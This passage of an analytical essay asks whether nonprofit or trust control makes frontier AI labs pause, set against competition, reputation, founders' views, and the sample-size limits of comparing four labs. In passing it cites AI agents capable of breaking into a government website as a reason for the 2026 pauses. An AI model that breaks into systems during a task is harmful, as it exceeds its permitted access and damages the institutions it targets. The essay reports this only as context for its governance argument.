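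There were many other reasons to slow down, including the attack on Hugging Face and the investigations that followed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September researchers were resigning and issuing public warnings, and that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A lab in that position loses less by pausing a training run. Some commenters on the August pause suspected that "safety" might be a respectable way to explain a run that had gone badly. 刘 notes that outsiders can hardly tell a pause for safety from a pause after a bad run.

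In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies with very different owners signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support international efforts to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They said each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A lab that ignored so many of its researchers would risk losing some of them, whoever owned it.

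Companies without a mission-bound controller hold products back too. Google, which no nonprofit or trust controls, had a conversational model called LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but had not released it widely. Its executives cited the risk to the company's reputation. The case differs from the pauses of 2026, since a chatbot that says something offensive is a much smaller problem than an agent that breaks into a government website. But it shows that concern for reputation can produce the same kind of delay as concern for a mission.

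Chance could explain the result even in a perfect comparison of four labs. Suppose all four were in the same situation, two had mission-bound controllers, and only those two paused. If ownership had no effect and two labs were going to pause regardless, the chance of it being those two would be one in six. The Danish study had a much larger sample, 394 foundation-owned firms, and its most interesting difference still disappeared when the researchers used family firms as a better comparison group. For AI labs, the equivalent of a family firm would be one that its founder firmly controls, such as Meta. Anthropic's founders also have a lot of power, so its caution might reflect their views more than the trust's.

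Studying more labs would reduce the role of chance, but founders would still choose their own structures. The concerns that led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI could explain both the trust and the delay, in which case Anthropic would have delayed even without the trust. Kusterer and Schmitz could avoid this problem because they assigned ownership in an experiment, which nobody can do with AI labs.

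Following one lab over time keeps the founders and the history the same, but other things change. OpenAI weakened its nonprofit's control in October 2025, and its most visible pauses came the following year. Its models had also become much more dangerous, which is a better explanation for the pauses than weaker nonprofit control.

If the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee blocked a release that OpenAI's managers wanted, and the decision held despite pressure from Microsoft and the staff, that would be good evidence that the nonprofit's control affects what the lab does, and more informative than another pause. Investors' reaction would also matter, because Besley and Ghatak's argument depends on investors continuing to put effort into the lab after its owner has refused them something.
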